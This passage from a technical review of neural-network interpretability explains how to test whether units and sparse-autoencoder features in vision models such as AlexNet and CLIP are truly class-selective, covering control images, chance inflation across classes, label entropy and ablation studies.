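Unrelated classes, such as cars and chairs for a supposed dog unit, reveal generic units, which respond to them too. They are the easiest controls to find but the weakest test of a specific label, since a unit that detects fur or animals in general would also respond to dogs and not to cars or chairs.

Similar classes show how narrow the concept is. The most useful classes share some of the target's properties and lack others. For example, cats have fur and four legs like a dog, and foxes also have a similar muzzle. The choice depends on the label. Other terriers are essential controls for "Lakeland terrier" but useless for "dog", since they are dogs themselves.

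Scrambled and texture-matched pictures keep an object's parts or texture but destroy its overall shape. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, used both to check units that seemed to prefer faces. They showed the units faces that had been cut into small patches and shuffled, and texforms, which keep a picture's texture statistics but make it unrecognisable. The units responded more to whole faces than to either kind of altered face, and no more to the altered faces than to other objects. An eye or a patch of skin was therefore not enough to activate them. Unit R, by contrast, should still respond to a shuffled dog, because the patches still show fur.

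Shuffling adds straight edges where the patches meet, and these edges alone could raise or lower a response. Responses to shuffled cars and chairs would show how large that effect is.

Moving the object tests whether the unit prefers one part of the image, and removing it tests whether the unit needs an object at all. If a dog on a lawn is replaced with a grey rectangle, the rectangle is itself conspicuous, so an attention-like unit might stay active and be mistaken for one that is always active. Filling the gap with more lawn avoids this.

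Swapping backgrounds separates a unit's response to an object from its response to the object's usual setting. For example, placing a dog and a car each on a lawn and on a road gives four pictures. A dog unit should be active on both dog pictures, and a lawn unit on both lawn pictures. A unit that is active only for the dog on the lawn depends on the combination. Cutting and pasting leaves artificial outlines, so the researcher should also cut out each object and paste it back onto its original background for comparison.

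Baek and colleagues used a simpler method, placing every item on a scrambled background. This rules out each item's usual setting as an explanation for the results, but it cannot show whether the same unit would respond to that setting in an ordinary photograph.

### Why the best of 1,000 classes looks selective

Even good controls can mislead if the same pictures serve both to choose a label and to test it. Suppose a unit is active on a random 10% of pictures, whatever they show. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures per class, so the unit will be active on about 5 of them in a typical class. By luck, some classes will have more. The chance of 13 or more in any one class is

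$$P(X\ge 13)=\sum_{k=13}^{50}\binom{50}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{50-k}\approx 0.001 .$$

With 1,000 classes, about one should reach 13 by chance. A researcher who labelled the unit with its best class would report a hit rate of 26% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The unit would seem to be active 2.6 times as often on that class as elsewhere, although it has no preference. It would be active on about 5 of 50 new pictures of that class.

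The inflation is worse for small classes, as the same calculation shows.

| Pictures per class | True rate in every class | Typical rate in the best of 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 50% |
| 50 | 10% | 26% |
| 500 | 10% | about 15% |

Luck of this kind could easily explain a modest preference for a class with a few dozen pictures, and trying many thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely. It cannot explain the Monarch unit in AlexNet, because that unit's high hit rate held across more than 1,200 pictures of Monarchs.

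The remedy is to choose the label on some pictures and test it on others:

1. Split the pictures of every category into a choosing half and a testing half. Keep near-duplicates, such as several photographs of the same dog, on the same side.
2. On the choosing half, pick the label.
3. Still on the choosing half, fix the pooling rule and the threshold.
4. On the testing half, count how often the unit is active in every category, without changing the label or the threshold.
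5. Report all the categories, including the awkward ones, with the number of pictures and an interval for each rate.
6. Correct for the number of units and classes tried, including those that led nowhere.

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) used a split like this in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* to find the ImageNet classes that depended most on a group of units. They picked the ten most affected classes using half of the validation images and measured the effect on the other half.

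The intervals in step 5 show how much a rate could change with a different sample of pictures. If unit Q's rates came from 100 pictures per category, their 95% Wilson intervals would be 83–94% for dogs and 22–40% for cats. With 20 pictures per category, they would be 70–97% and 15–52%. Q would still clearly respond more often to dogs than to cats, but its false-alarm rate for cats would be much less certain.

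For step 6, the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With one unit and 1,000 classes, a level of 5% becomes 0.005%, and the random unit would need 16 of 50 pictures in some class to pass. With 768 units and 1,000 classes, it would need 20 of 50. If each unit's label is chosen on one half of the pictures and tested on the other, there are only 768 tests instead of 768,000, and 16 of 50 fresh pictures are enough again.

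A less strict correction controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the units that pass. At a limit of 5%, a researcher who finds 100 selective units should expect no more than about five to be false positives.

Splitting an image collection in half leaves its peculiarities in both halves. If nearly every dog in the collection stands on grass, a unit that responds to grass will look like a dog unit both in the half used to select units and in the half used to test them. Only a second collection with different framing and backgrounds can expose this error. The clearest evidence that this matters comes from experiments that used images from neuroscience.

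### Category tests from neuroscience

Neuroscientists use a standard set of pictures, called a localizer, to look for brain regions that respond most to one category. The set typically includes faces, bodies, scenes, words and objects. Studies of networks that use this method usually require a unit to respond more to its preferred category than to each of the others separately, which is stricter than comparing that category with the rest combined. Unit R would pass the combined comparison for dogs, with 90% against an average of 35%, but fail the separate comparison with cats.

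Baek and colleagues applied such a test to untrained AlexNets with random weights. They used six categories: faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. The pictures had similar brightness, contrast, size and position across categories, and the researchers used 200 from each to select units. They treated each position in each channel as a separate unit, which gives 13 × 13 × 256 = 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded more to faces than to the other categories (rank-sum test, p < 0.001).

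Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 units per network passed, or 0.58% of the layer's 43,264 units. The researchers did not correct for the number of units tested, but false positives cannot explain the result. A two-sided level of 0.001 leaves 0.0005 for differences in favour of faces, so if faces and other objects affected the units equally, at most about 22 units should pass by chance.

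Faces were not special in these networks. Among the units whose preferred images the researchers reconstructed, 465 preferred faces and 772 preferred horns. The researchers tested random networks on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and found units selective for 39 of them. Classes whose images produced similar responses across the layer tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.585). Random filters evidently respond differently to different shapes, so some of them will respond most strongly to a distinctive shape.

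An untrained network is a useful control for claims about learning. If a trained network has 300 units that pass a test for face selectivity and an untrained network with the same architecture has 250, the count is poor evidence that the trained network learned to detect faces. The comparison does not show that any particular unit in the trained network is unselective.

Prince and colleagues tested whether such preferences hold for a different set of pictures. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet without labels, teaching it to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Their localizer had 288 grey pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, plus 144 scrambled ones. To count as preferring a category, a unit had to pass a t-test against every other category, with the false discovery rate held below 5%. In layer fc6, 35.7% of the units preferred faces, bodies,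 scenes or words, compared with 14.6% in an untrained AlexNet.

They then ran the same tests with 400 colour pictures from another collection, 80 per category. This collection had many kinds of objects, whereas the localizer's objects were all cars and guitars. Units kept their preferences in the trained network but not in the untrained one.

This seems to contradict Baek and colleagues, whose units responded more to new faces, but the four new sets in that study contained only faces. A unit could pass the test because something about the original hands, horns, flowers and chairs kept its response to them low. A simple classifier could also use a single face unit to tell held-back faces from held-back objects better than chance, but those pictures came from the original collection. The test with new pictures in every category is stronger. Its results suggest that random networks contain units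 that can separate the categories in a particular collection but would often fail on others.

Janini and Cichy (2026), in *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, selected units in ResNet-50 networks with one set of pictures and tested them on two others, one with colour pictures on white and one with grey pictures on scrambled backgrounds. In the final stage of eight trained networks, 3.6% of units preferred faces and 3.2% preferred scenes, and both groups kept their preferences on the test sets. Units from an untrained network and from earlier layers of the trained networks lost theirs. An early unit might have preferred the faces in the selection pictures for their colour or texture, which changed in the other sets.

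Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, tested the widest range of networks, 35 trained and 20 untrained, including vision transformers. They required a t-value above 7 in every comparison. None of the untrained networks met this standard across faces, bodies and scenes. Some units in the untrained networks passed at a t-value of 3, but their preferences did not consistently carry over to new pictures.

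Both studies averaged the responses of all the selected units before checking them on new pictures. The average can still show a preference even if many of the individual units no longer do, so labeling a single unit requires repeating the check for that unit.

A high t-value does not guarantee a useful label, just as a low p-value did not for the "central reservation" neuron. Suppose a unit's value is 1 when active and 0 otherwise, and it is active on 90% of faces and 66% of the pictures in every other category. With 288 pictures per category, its t-value is just over 7, which chance would almost never produce. But its likelihood ratio is only 1.36 (90/66), so its activity is very weak evidence of a face.

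Prince and colleagues also tried a rule based directly on the size of the difference, requiring a unit's average response to its preferred category to be at least twice its average for each other category. Only Q of the four invented units passes, with 90 against 30, if each unit has a constant value whenever it is active. In the real network, units chosen by the two rules had very similar average responses to the new pictures, so using the more lenient t-test seems to have done little harm there.

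### What drives a selective unit outside its category

A unit that passes all these tests may still respond to some pictures from other categories. Experiments on monkeys suggest that these responses are worth examining, because they can reveal what the unit detects.

Macaques have clusters of neurons that respond more to faces than to other objects. These neurons are called face cells. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, analysed how neurons in and around these clusters responded to hundreds of objects that were not faces. The pattern of a neuron's responses to those objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces, and colour and simple shape did not explain the connection. The result fits better with cells that respond to visual features that are more common or stronger in faces than with cells that detect only faces. If the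 cells detected only faces, their responses to other objects should have predicted little about their preference for faces.

Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, tested the same idea on neurons that prefer bodies. They recorded from sites in two regions of the macaque brain while the animals looked at 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in various poses. For each site, they fitted a model that predicts the response as a weighted sum of features from a trained ResNet-50,

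$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i a_i ,$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The fitting used only pictures of bodies. The researchers then used the model to predict responses to objects, which they had drawn from a collection of 6,857. The predictions correlated positively and significantly with the recorded responses at 93.7% of the sites in one region and 95.3% in the other.

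The features that made a site respond more to one body than another thus also helped explain its responses to objects. Long objects tended to match arms and shoulders, and some stubby objects matched crouching poses. But a significant correlation can be small, and some objects that activated a site strongly had no good match among the bodies. The study supports shared features but doesn't show that they explain everything these neurons do.

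The idea holds only partly for face cells. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (2026) describes pictures by the activations they produce in AlexNet and finds the direction in this space along which each cell's response increases. The directions found with objects did not correlate with those found with faces, although the two agreed at first. About 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the direction for faces switched. Face cells may therefore use features shared with objects to detect a face and different features to examine it. An ordinary image-recognition network computes each unit's response to a picture only once, so it probably resembles the early phase more closely.

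Similar overlaps appear in networks. Janini and Cichy found that face-selective units in all eight of their networks responded more to curved textures and objects, such as bubbles and round chairs, than to angular ones. Scene-selective units had the opposite preference. Testing a face unit against cars, houses and square chairs would therefore make it look more specific than it is, and round objects such as clocks, balls and plates would be harder controls.

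Dipani and Ratan Murty found other cues that a standard localizer does not reveal. Face-selective units in networks distinguished human from animal faces more sharply than the face region of the human brain does. Body-selective units depended heavily on visible limbs and bare skin. Different localizers also picked out very different sets of units in the same network. Animal faces and fully clothed people would be sensible additions to the controls for face- and body-selective units.

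The same approach works for an ordinary unit with a doubtful label. A researcher can follow up Q's 30% for cats by comparing the cats that activate it with those that don't. If most of the cats that activate it are in profile with the muzzle showing, that suggests a new label, which then needs to be tested on new pictures.

### Maps that highlight the object for any unit

Studies of single units often include a map that highlights the part of a picture driving the unit. When the map for a supposed dog unit outlines the dog, the outline may depend more on the picture and the mapping method than on the unit, so it may be weak support for the label.

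Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, studied deconvolution, a popular method that runs a network in reverse to turn activations back into an image. They note that the meaning of its images is not entirely clear because the method rests on heuristics. They compared it with related methods and used reversed networks to separate foreground objects from backgrounds. A method that outlines the foreground well could conceivably draw a dog-shaped map even for a unit that has little to do with dogs. Lappe and colleagues cite later tests in which some mapping methods relied too strongly on the input picture and were, to varying degrees, independent of the network. They chose plain backpropagation, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change an activation, because it had not shown this bias.

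A simple control is to compare different units' maps for the same picture. In a photograph of a dog beside a car, Q's map should cover the dog, a car unit's map should cover the car, and P's map should cover both. A photograph of a dog alone on a lawn would be useless here because the dog is the whole foreground. If the maps for Q, the car unit and a few randomly chosen units all outline the same things, they are no evidence for any of the labels. The correlation between the maps measures their similarity. Recomputing a map after randomizing the network's weights shows how much of it comes from the picture's edges.

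A map should also be able to come out nearly blank. Lappe and colleagues built this into their method, which highlights what an object and a body have in common for a given site. They first measure how similar the two pictures are in the features that matter to the site:

$$s=\sum_i \beta_i,\qquad \beta_i=\frac{(a_i w_i)(b_i w_i)}{\|a\odot w\|\,\|b\odot w\|},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the activations of feature $i$ for the two pictures and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each picture's map is the sum of the features' pixel maps $g_i$, scaled to length 1 and weighted by $\beta_i$. As long as no activation is negative,

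$$\Big\|\sum_i \beta_i g_i\Big\|\le \sum_i \beta_i = s .$$

When the pictures share little that matters to the site, $s$ is small and the map has to be faint.

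## Class spread in sparse features

Choosing control categories by hand is practical for a few units, but a sparse autoencoder produces tens of thousands of features. Spending one minute on each of 49,152 features would take more than 100 eight-hour days. Researchers therefore sort features automatically, often by how widely each feature's activation spreads across the classes of a labelled dataset.

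The same sorting would work less well on the transformer's own activations. The CLS token mixes many visual attributes (*Sparsity as a Key*, 2026), so the class spread of any one of its entries would mostly reflect that mixture.

### Four statistics for each feature

Lim and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the 11th of 12 layers of CLIP's ViT-B/16, using the patches as well as the CLS token. On average, 149 of the 49,152 features are active on a token, or 0.3%. Besides activation frequency, they computed three statistics for each feature:

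- Mean activation is the feature's average value over only the images that activate it, so a rare feature can still score high.
- Label entropy measures how evenly its activation spreads over the classes.
- Label standard deviation measures how far apart those classes are in ImageNet's ordering.

The two label statistics use only the feature's reference images, the ones with its highest mean activation over patches.

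Activation frequency depends partly on how the autoencoder was trained. Lim and colleagues varied λ, the weight of the penalty on total activation, in autoencoders trained on the CLS token of a larger CLIP model. On average, 17,571 features were active with no penalty, 29 with λ at 0.00008, and 6 with λ at 0.0008. A frequency that looks high in one autoencoder may therefore be ordinary in another.

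Some researchers treat rare activation as a sign that a feature is specific. *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which applies a sparse autoencoder to a network that detects manipulated images, describes an ideal "exclusive" feature as active on only a few images and a generic one as active on many. By this rule, a feature that detected fakes perfectly would count as generic if half the test images were fakes.

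### Label entropy

Let $s_c$ be a feature's total activation on its reference images from class $c$. The share of that class and the label entropy are

$$p_c=\frac{s_c}{\sum_{c'} s_{c'}},\qquad H=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c ,$$

where classes with no activation add nothing to the sum. Three cases show the scale:

- If all the activation comes from one class, $p_c=1$ and $H=-\ln 1=0$.
- If two classes contribute equally, $H=-2\times\tfrac12\ln\tfrac12=\ln 2\approx 0.69$.
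- If 1,000 classes contribute equally, $H=\ln 1000\approx 6.91$, the highest value possible on ImageNet.

In general, $n$ equal classes give $\ln n$, so $e^H$ is the number of equal classes that would produce the same entropy.

The number of reference images also limits the score. Ten images can come from at most ten classes, so even a feature that is active on every image cannot score above $\ln 10\approx 2.30$.

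Very different features can have similar values. A feature that divides its activation equally between two classes scores 0.69. One that has 90% of its activation on one class and the rest spread evenly over 100 others scores 0.79, although its activation indicates a single class much more clearly.

### Rare and frequent features in CLIP

When Lim and colleagues plotted activation frequency against mean activation, most features fell into two large clusters, one of features that activated rarely and weakly and one of features that activated often and strongly. Many of the rare, weak features with high label entropy were uninterpretable. The frequent, strong cluster contained more interpretable features. Among the interpretable ones, low entropy was associated with a distinct meaning, such as a single class, and high entropy with a style that the reference images shared.

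Frequency therefore carries some information about a feature, but it does not show what the feature represents, since the frequent cluster contains both class and style features. The frequent features were also the strong ones, so it is unclear how much of the pattern is due to frequency. The evidence consists of examples rather than counts, and the researchers warn that the statistics do not guarantee interpretability.

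Some meanings don't correspond to class labels. One feature detects the written word "MILK", which could appear on a bottle, a truck or a shop front. Masking the features most active on each class sharply lowers CLIP's accuracy, so the network relies on them, but masking doesn't measure how many classes share each feature.

The statistics also change with the probe set. One feature's reference images from ImageNet showed hockey or skating. The same feature had a low mean activation on collections of flower and pet images, and its top images there had no clear connection to hockey. Someone who had only those collections could mistake it for a noisy feature.

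### Weighting by class coverage

A simpler way to measure class spread is to count the classes in which a feature is ever active. Zhou, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection*, use this count to choose training pictures, with the aim of making training faster. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's summary of each picture and take the most frequently active features as the set $\mathcal F$. Picture $i$ then gets the score

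$$\mathrm{Rep}(i)=\sum_{j\in\mathcal F,\;a_{ij}>0}\frac{1}{c_j},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the activation of feature $j$ and $c_j$ is the number of classes with at least one picture that activates it.

The researchers divide the high-frequency features into class-specific and "universal" ones, and illustrate each kind with one feature and its top nine pictures. The class-specific feature is strongly active only on streetcars. The universal feature is strongly active on plain-background pictures from several classes.

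The nine pictures that activate the universal feature most strongly are not enough to tell whether it responds to plain backgrounds or to objects that stand out against them. Testing it on pictures of empty walls and of objects in cluttered rooms could settle the question.

The weight $1/c_j$ has a more serious problem, because a single image is enough to add a class. A feature that is active only on streetcars has a weight of 1. One stray activation on a bus lowers its weight to 0.5, the same as for a feature that is active equally often on both.

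In a large collection, even a very low false-alarm rate adds many classes. The table gives expected values for invented features on 1,000 classes with 1,300 pictures each, assuming that false alarms fall evenly over the other classes. The last column instead uses $e^{-H}$ as the weight, where $H$ is the entropy calculated from all pictures, assuming the same activation on every active picture.

| Feature active on | Classes counted | Weight $1/c_j$ | Weight $e^{-H}$ |
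|---|---|---|---|
| All streetcars, nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All streetcars and one bus | 2 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 95% of streetcars, 0.01% of other pictures | about 123 | 0.008 | 0.46 |
| 95% of streetcars, 0.1% of other pictures | about 728 | 0.0014 | 0.02 |
| Every picture | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The feature with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is active 950 times as often on streetcars as on other pictures, yet its coverage weight is close to that of an always-on feature. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in similar classes, such as buses and trains, which would reduce the distortion.

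CIFAR-10, one of the datasets in the study, has ten classes with 5,000 training pictures each. A feature with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would activate on about five pictures in every other class, so its weight would almost always be 1/10, the same as for an always-on feature.

In the study, dropping the whole score $\mathrm{Rep}$ lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.1% to 78.1%, which suggests that the score helps select useful pictures. But the accuracy results do not show whether the weights separate class-specific features from universal ones, because the gain could come from favouring common features.

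### Training features to predict failures

Class spread also depends on what the autoencoder is trained to do. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, wanted to predict when CLIP would misclassify a picture, and trained an autoencoder with 49,152 features in three stages:

1. They trained it in the usual way on ImageNet.
2. They froze it and trained a small classifier on its features. For each picture, they averaged every feature over all tokens and kept the 300 highest values. From these, the classifier predicted one of four outcomes: a correct answer, an error on an ordinary picture, an error on a corrupted picture (blurred, for example), or an error on a picture altered to fool the network.
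3. They trained the autoencoder and the classifier together, so that mistakes in predicting failures also changed the features.

They compared the result with a standard autoencoder trained only to reconstruct activations sparsely. They also inspected the top ten pictures for each of the features with the highest mean activation, and counted a feature as class-consistent if its pictures shared a concept tied to a class.

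| | Standard | Trained on failures |
|---|---|---|
| Mean label entropy | 2.598 | 1.955 |
| Class-consistent among the strongest 5% of features | 457 of 2,458 (18.6%) | 627 of 2,458 (25.5%) |
| Class-consistent among the strongest 1% | 23.8% | 44.1% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.0015 | 0.0019 |

These entropies are on a different scale from the worked cases above. Ma and colleagues define $p_c$ as the fraction of a feature's top ten pictures that belong to class $c$, without weighting by activation. With natural logarithms, the maximum entropy would be 2.30, so a mean of 2.598 must use another base. If the base is 2, the drop is roughly equivalent to going from six equally common classes to four.

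Part of that drop may reflect rarer activation rather than more specific meaning, because training on failures also made the rare features rarer. A feature that is active on only three pictures cannot have an entropy above $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ if the entropy is calculated from only those pictures. The paper does not explain how it treats such features. The inspection of strong features is better evidence that training on failures made features more class-specific, though the paper does not report who judged the pictures or whether they knew which autoencoder each feature came from.

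The third stage also exposed the autoencoder to corrupted and altered pictures. A fairer comparison would continue to train the standard autoencoder on the same pictures without the failure labels.

Ma and colleagues also counted the low-entropy features among the 1,000 features most often active on each group of pictures. They found 703 for pictures that CLIP classified correctly and 586 for ordinary pictures that it misclassified. They conclude that ambiguous or style-related concepts replace class-specific ones when CLIP fails. The difference is large, but the pictures that CLIP misclassifies may also show their subject less clearly.

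"Class-specific" is probably too strong for many of those 703 features. A feature limited to one ImageNet class can be active on at most about 0.1% of the pictures in a balanced collection. In Lim and colleagues' autoencoder, which has the same size and uses the same layer, the average feature is active on 0.3% of tokens, so the 1,000 most frequent features must average at least as much. Many of the frequent features in *FailSAE* are therefore likely to be active well beyond one class, even if their top ten pictures all come from that class.

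### Where label entropy misleads

Entropy computed from a unit's top pictures ignores its weaker responses. This can matter a lot, as the butterfly unit that Gale and colleagues found in AlexNet shows. Of its 60 top pictures, 59 show Monarchs. If all 60 count equally, the label entropy is 0.08, close to that of a perfect class detector.

The unit's entropy over all pictures must be far higher. Its mean selectivity of 0.92 implies that Monarchs account for only about 4% of its total activation. No other class has a higher average, and no class has more than 1,300 pictures, so none can account for much more than 4%. The entropy is therefore at least 3.1, the value for activation spread equally over 22 classes. Computing entropy from all pictures avoids the problem, but if a unit has many weak responses, they may make up most of the total.

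Label entropy also depends on how finely the collection divides its classes. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, so a feature equally active on all of them scores $\ln 118\approx 4.77$. If the collection had a single class for dogs, the same feature would score 0. Likewise, the gull feature 511 in CLIP would look spread out if each bird species were its own class, but specific if all gulls formed one class.

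Coarse labels cause the opposite error. *SALVE* (2025) uses average activation per class to show that an autoencoder trained on a ViT-B/16 has class-specific features, including one for the English springer, a breed of spaniel. If that breed is the only dog among the classes, a feature that responds to any dog would look just as specific.

Label standard deviation is meant to distinguish features that entropy alone does not. Lim and colleagues compare a dog feature with a feature for the colour blue. Both have high entropy, but the dog breeds are close together in ImageNet's class ordering, while blue things are scattered across it. If the statistic uses ImageNet's class numbers, as it appears to, a feature spread evenly over the dog breeds has a standard deviation of 34, compared with 289 for one spread evenly over all 1,000 classes.

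The standard deviation of class numbers works for dogs because their classes are numbered consecutively from 151 to 268. But many manufactured objects are numbered in roughly alphabetical order. "Airliner" is number 404 and "warplane" is number 895, so a feature equally active on both would have a standard deviation of about 245, almost as high as for a feature active on everything. Grouping the classes by meaning and recomputing the entropy for each grouping would be safer.

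High entropy also does not distinguish a generic unit from one that responds to several unrelated concepts. A unit that responds to any conspicuous object could have an entropy of 6.91, and one that responds to 300 unrelated classes could have an entropy of 5.70. But a feature for a style found in 300 classes could also score 5.70. Examining what drives these units' responses helps to tell them apart.

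### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, separate a unit's concepts by looking at the previous layer. They assume that if a unit responds to both dogs and violins, different units in that layer must cause the two responses. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the patches on which the unit has its highest activations.
2. For each patch, multiply each input from the previous layer by its weight. The resulting list shows how much each input contributed. Scale the list to length 1, so that only the pattern of contributions matters.
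3. Group similar lists with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of groups itself.
4. Replace the unit with one subunit per group. If an input contributes much more to some groups than to the others, its weight goes to those groups' subunits. Otherwise, all subunits share the weight equally.

Suppose a unit has three inputs with weights 2, 3 and 1. On a patch showing a dog, the inputs are 4, 0 and 1, which gives $8+0+1=9$. On a violin they are 0, 3 and 1, which gives $0+9+1=10$. The method would give the dog subunit the weights 2, 0 and 0.5, and the violin subunit 0, 3 and 0.5. The dog patch then activates the dog and violin subunits at 8.5 and 0.5, and the violin patch activates them at 0.5 and 9.5. The activations still add up to 9 and 10, so later layers receive the same numbers as before.

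Bağcı and colleagues applied this to the last layer of DINOv2's ViT-B/14. They measured coherence, which is how similar a unit's top 100 pictures are in the network's own representation, and how well a single concept predicts the unit's activation on new pictures.

| | Original units | Subunits | Best sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of top pictures | 36.2 | 64.9 | 56.9 |
| Correlation with one concept's prediction | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
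| ImageNet accuracy | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |

The last column gives the best value on each measure, and these values come from different autoencoders. The autoencoder that left accuracy almost unchanged scored only 22.6 for coherence, so the main advantage of splitting is improving coherence without losing accuracy. In a further test, three vision-language models compared grids of top pictures, and the subunits came second to Semi-NMF, a method that breaks activations into weighted sums of learned patterns.

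Predicting a unit's activation from one concept takes into account its weak responses as well as its strong ones, while its top pictures show only the strong ones. A correlation of 0.34 is a large improvement, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in a unit's activation, so one concept still leaves much of what most subunits do unexplained.

In one configuration, the method split 673 of the layer's 768 units. Random splits scored much worse, so having more units does not explain the improvement. Some of the 673 units may have responded to related concepts, because two groups could be two views of the same animal. The clustering also uses only the highest activations, so it can miss concepts that a unit responds to weakly.

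The contribution lists of an attention-like unit may form one group or several. They will form one group if the unit copies an earlier unit that already responds to any conspicuous object. If the unit instead adds up separate inputs for dogs, cars and chairs, the method may split it into a subunit for each, although the whole unit follows any of these objects. Splitting shows how a response arises, but the researcher still has to test the whole unit on moved and missing objects.

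The subunits also need different statistics from those used for sparse features. Their activations are nonzero on most pictures and can be negative, so counting the pictures with an activation above zero would reveal little about them.

### Features that change between training runs

Training an autoencoder again on the same data may produce different features, so a feature's statistics describe only one trained autoencoder. Bağcı and colleagues trained several kinds of autoencoder three times each, changing only the random starting values, and matched the features between runs. The average similarity was 13% for a basic sparse autoencoder and 87% for Archetypal SAE, which was designed to be stable.

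*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) examined this problem in what appear to be language models, measuring entropy over words and word fragments instead of image classes. Features that did not recur between runs were active less often on average, but both groups included many features with low entropy and many with high entropy. The low-entropy features that did not recur often responded to punctuation or word fragments. If the same holds for vision, low label entropy would not show that a feature would recur in a second autoencoder.

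## What removing a unit shows

The measures so far describe when a unit is active, but not whether the network uses its activity. A channel could detect dogs perfectly and still have almost no influence on the answer if the next layer gives it a weight near zero. To find out whether a unit matters, researchers use ablation. They remove the unit, usually by setting it to zero on every picture, and look at what the network then gets wrong.

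Removing a class-specific unit should impair recognition of one class or a few similar ones. Removing a generic unit should impair recognition of many classes if later layers rely on it, and none if they don't.

### Accuracy class by class

Testing the prediction requires a separate accuracy for each class. Let $A_c$ be the share of class $c$'s pictures that the intact network classifies correctly, and $A_c^{-u}$ the share after the removal of unit $u$. The class accuracy drop is

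$$\Delta_c(u)=A_c-A_c^{-u}.$$

If all $K$ classes have the same number of pictures, the drop in overall accuracy is the average, $\frac1K\sum_c\Delta_c(u)$.

Average accuracy can hide damage concentrated in a few classes. With 365 classes, overall accuracy falls by 0.14 points whether removing a unit lowers accuracy by 50 points on only one class or by 0.14 points on every class.

### Selective units and overall accuracy

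Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units one at a time from a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They compared each unit's mean selectivity (its average activation on the class it responds to most, relative to its average on the other classes) with how much removing it increased the network's total loss on test images.

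Selective units were no more important than the others. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in the digit network and −0.428 in the CIFAR-10 network. In the ImageNet network, removing highly selective channels did no more harm than removing unselective ones. The researchers suggested that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could be misleading.

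Depth may account for some of the negative correlation. Selectivity rises from early to late layers, and removing early channels does more damage, so pooling the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues looked at each layer separately, they found no relationship in the later layers, and most of the negative correlation came from the early layers.

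The bigger limitation is that total loss, the measure of damage, sums over all classes, so it cannot show whether a selective unit matters a great deal to one of them.

### Damage to particular classes

Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* and recorded the drop in accuracy for every class. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-18 separately on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

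Removing one AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on "youth hostel" by 23 points and on "bedroom" by 15. An average drop of 0.2 points across 365 classes adds up to 73 points, so these two classes account for roughly half of the net loss. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring".

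These units were typical of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. No single removal there lowered overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point, but more than half of the removals lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

Zhou and colleagues also reproduced the earlier finding that removing more selective units lowers overall accuracy less. Removing these units caused a larger drop in accuracy on the class each one affected most, so the two studies are compatible.

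Chance can inflate the drop in the worst-hit class, just as it can inflate a unit's score for its best class. Suppose removing a unit randomly turns 3% of the pictures in every class from right to wrong and another 3% from wrong to right. With 200 test pictures per class, as for Places, the worst of 365 classes would typically lose about 5 points. With 50 per class, as for ImageNet, the worst of 1,000 would lose about 12. The real rates are unknown, but a 10-point drop on ImageNet is clearly weaker evidence than one on Places.

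As a control, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a layer's activations as random mixtures of its units, removed one mixture at a time, and converted the rest back. In both AlexNet and ResNet-18, removing real units harmed the worst-hit class more than removing mixtures did. Both measurements select the worst-hit class, so luck in that selection cannot easily explain the difference.

A unit's class preferences only partly predict which class is harmed most when the unit is removed. Given each unit's selectivity for every class, a simple classifier identified the most harmed class correctly for 38% of the units in networks it had not been trained on. Random guessing among the 365 classes would be right less than 1% of the time.

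### Removing twenty units at once

In their 2020 study of VGG-16, Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one harmed recognition of a given kind of scene in training pictures. They then removed groups of units and measured the effect on held-out pictures.

The score for each class is its balanced accuracy, where chance is 50%. The table gives the results for "ski resort", along with the informedness calculated from them.

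| Units removed | Balanced accuracy for ski resorts | Informedness | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 0.63 | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | 0.28 | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 0.07 | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 0.55 | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across the 365 classes, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its balanced accuracy to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

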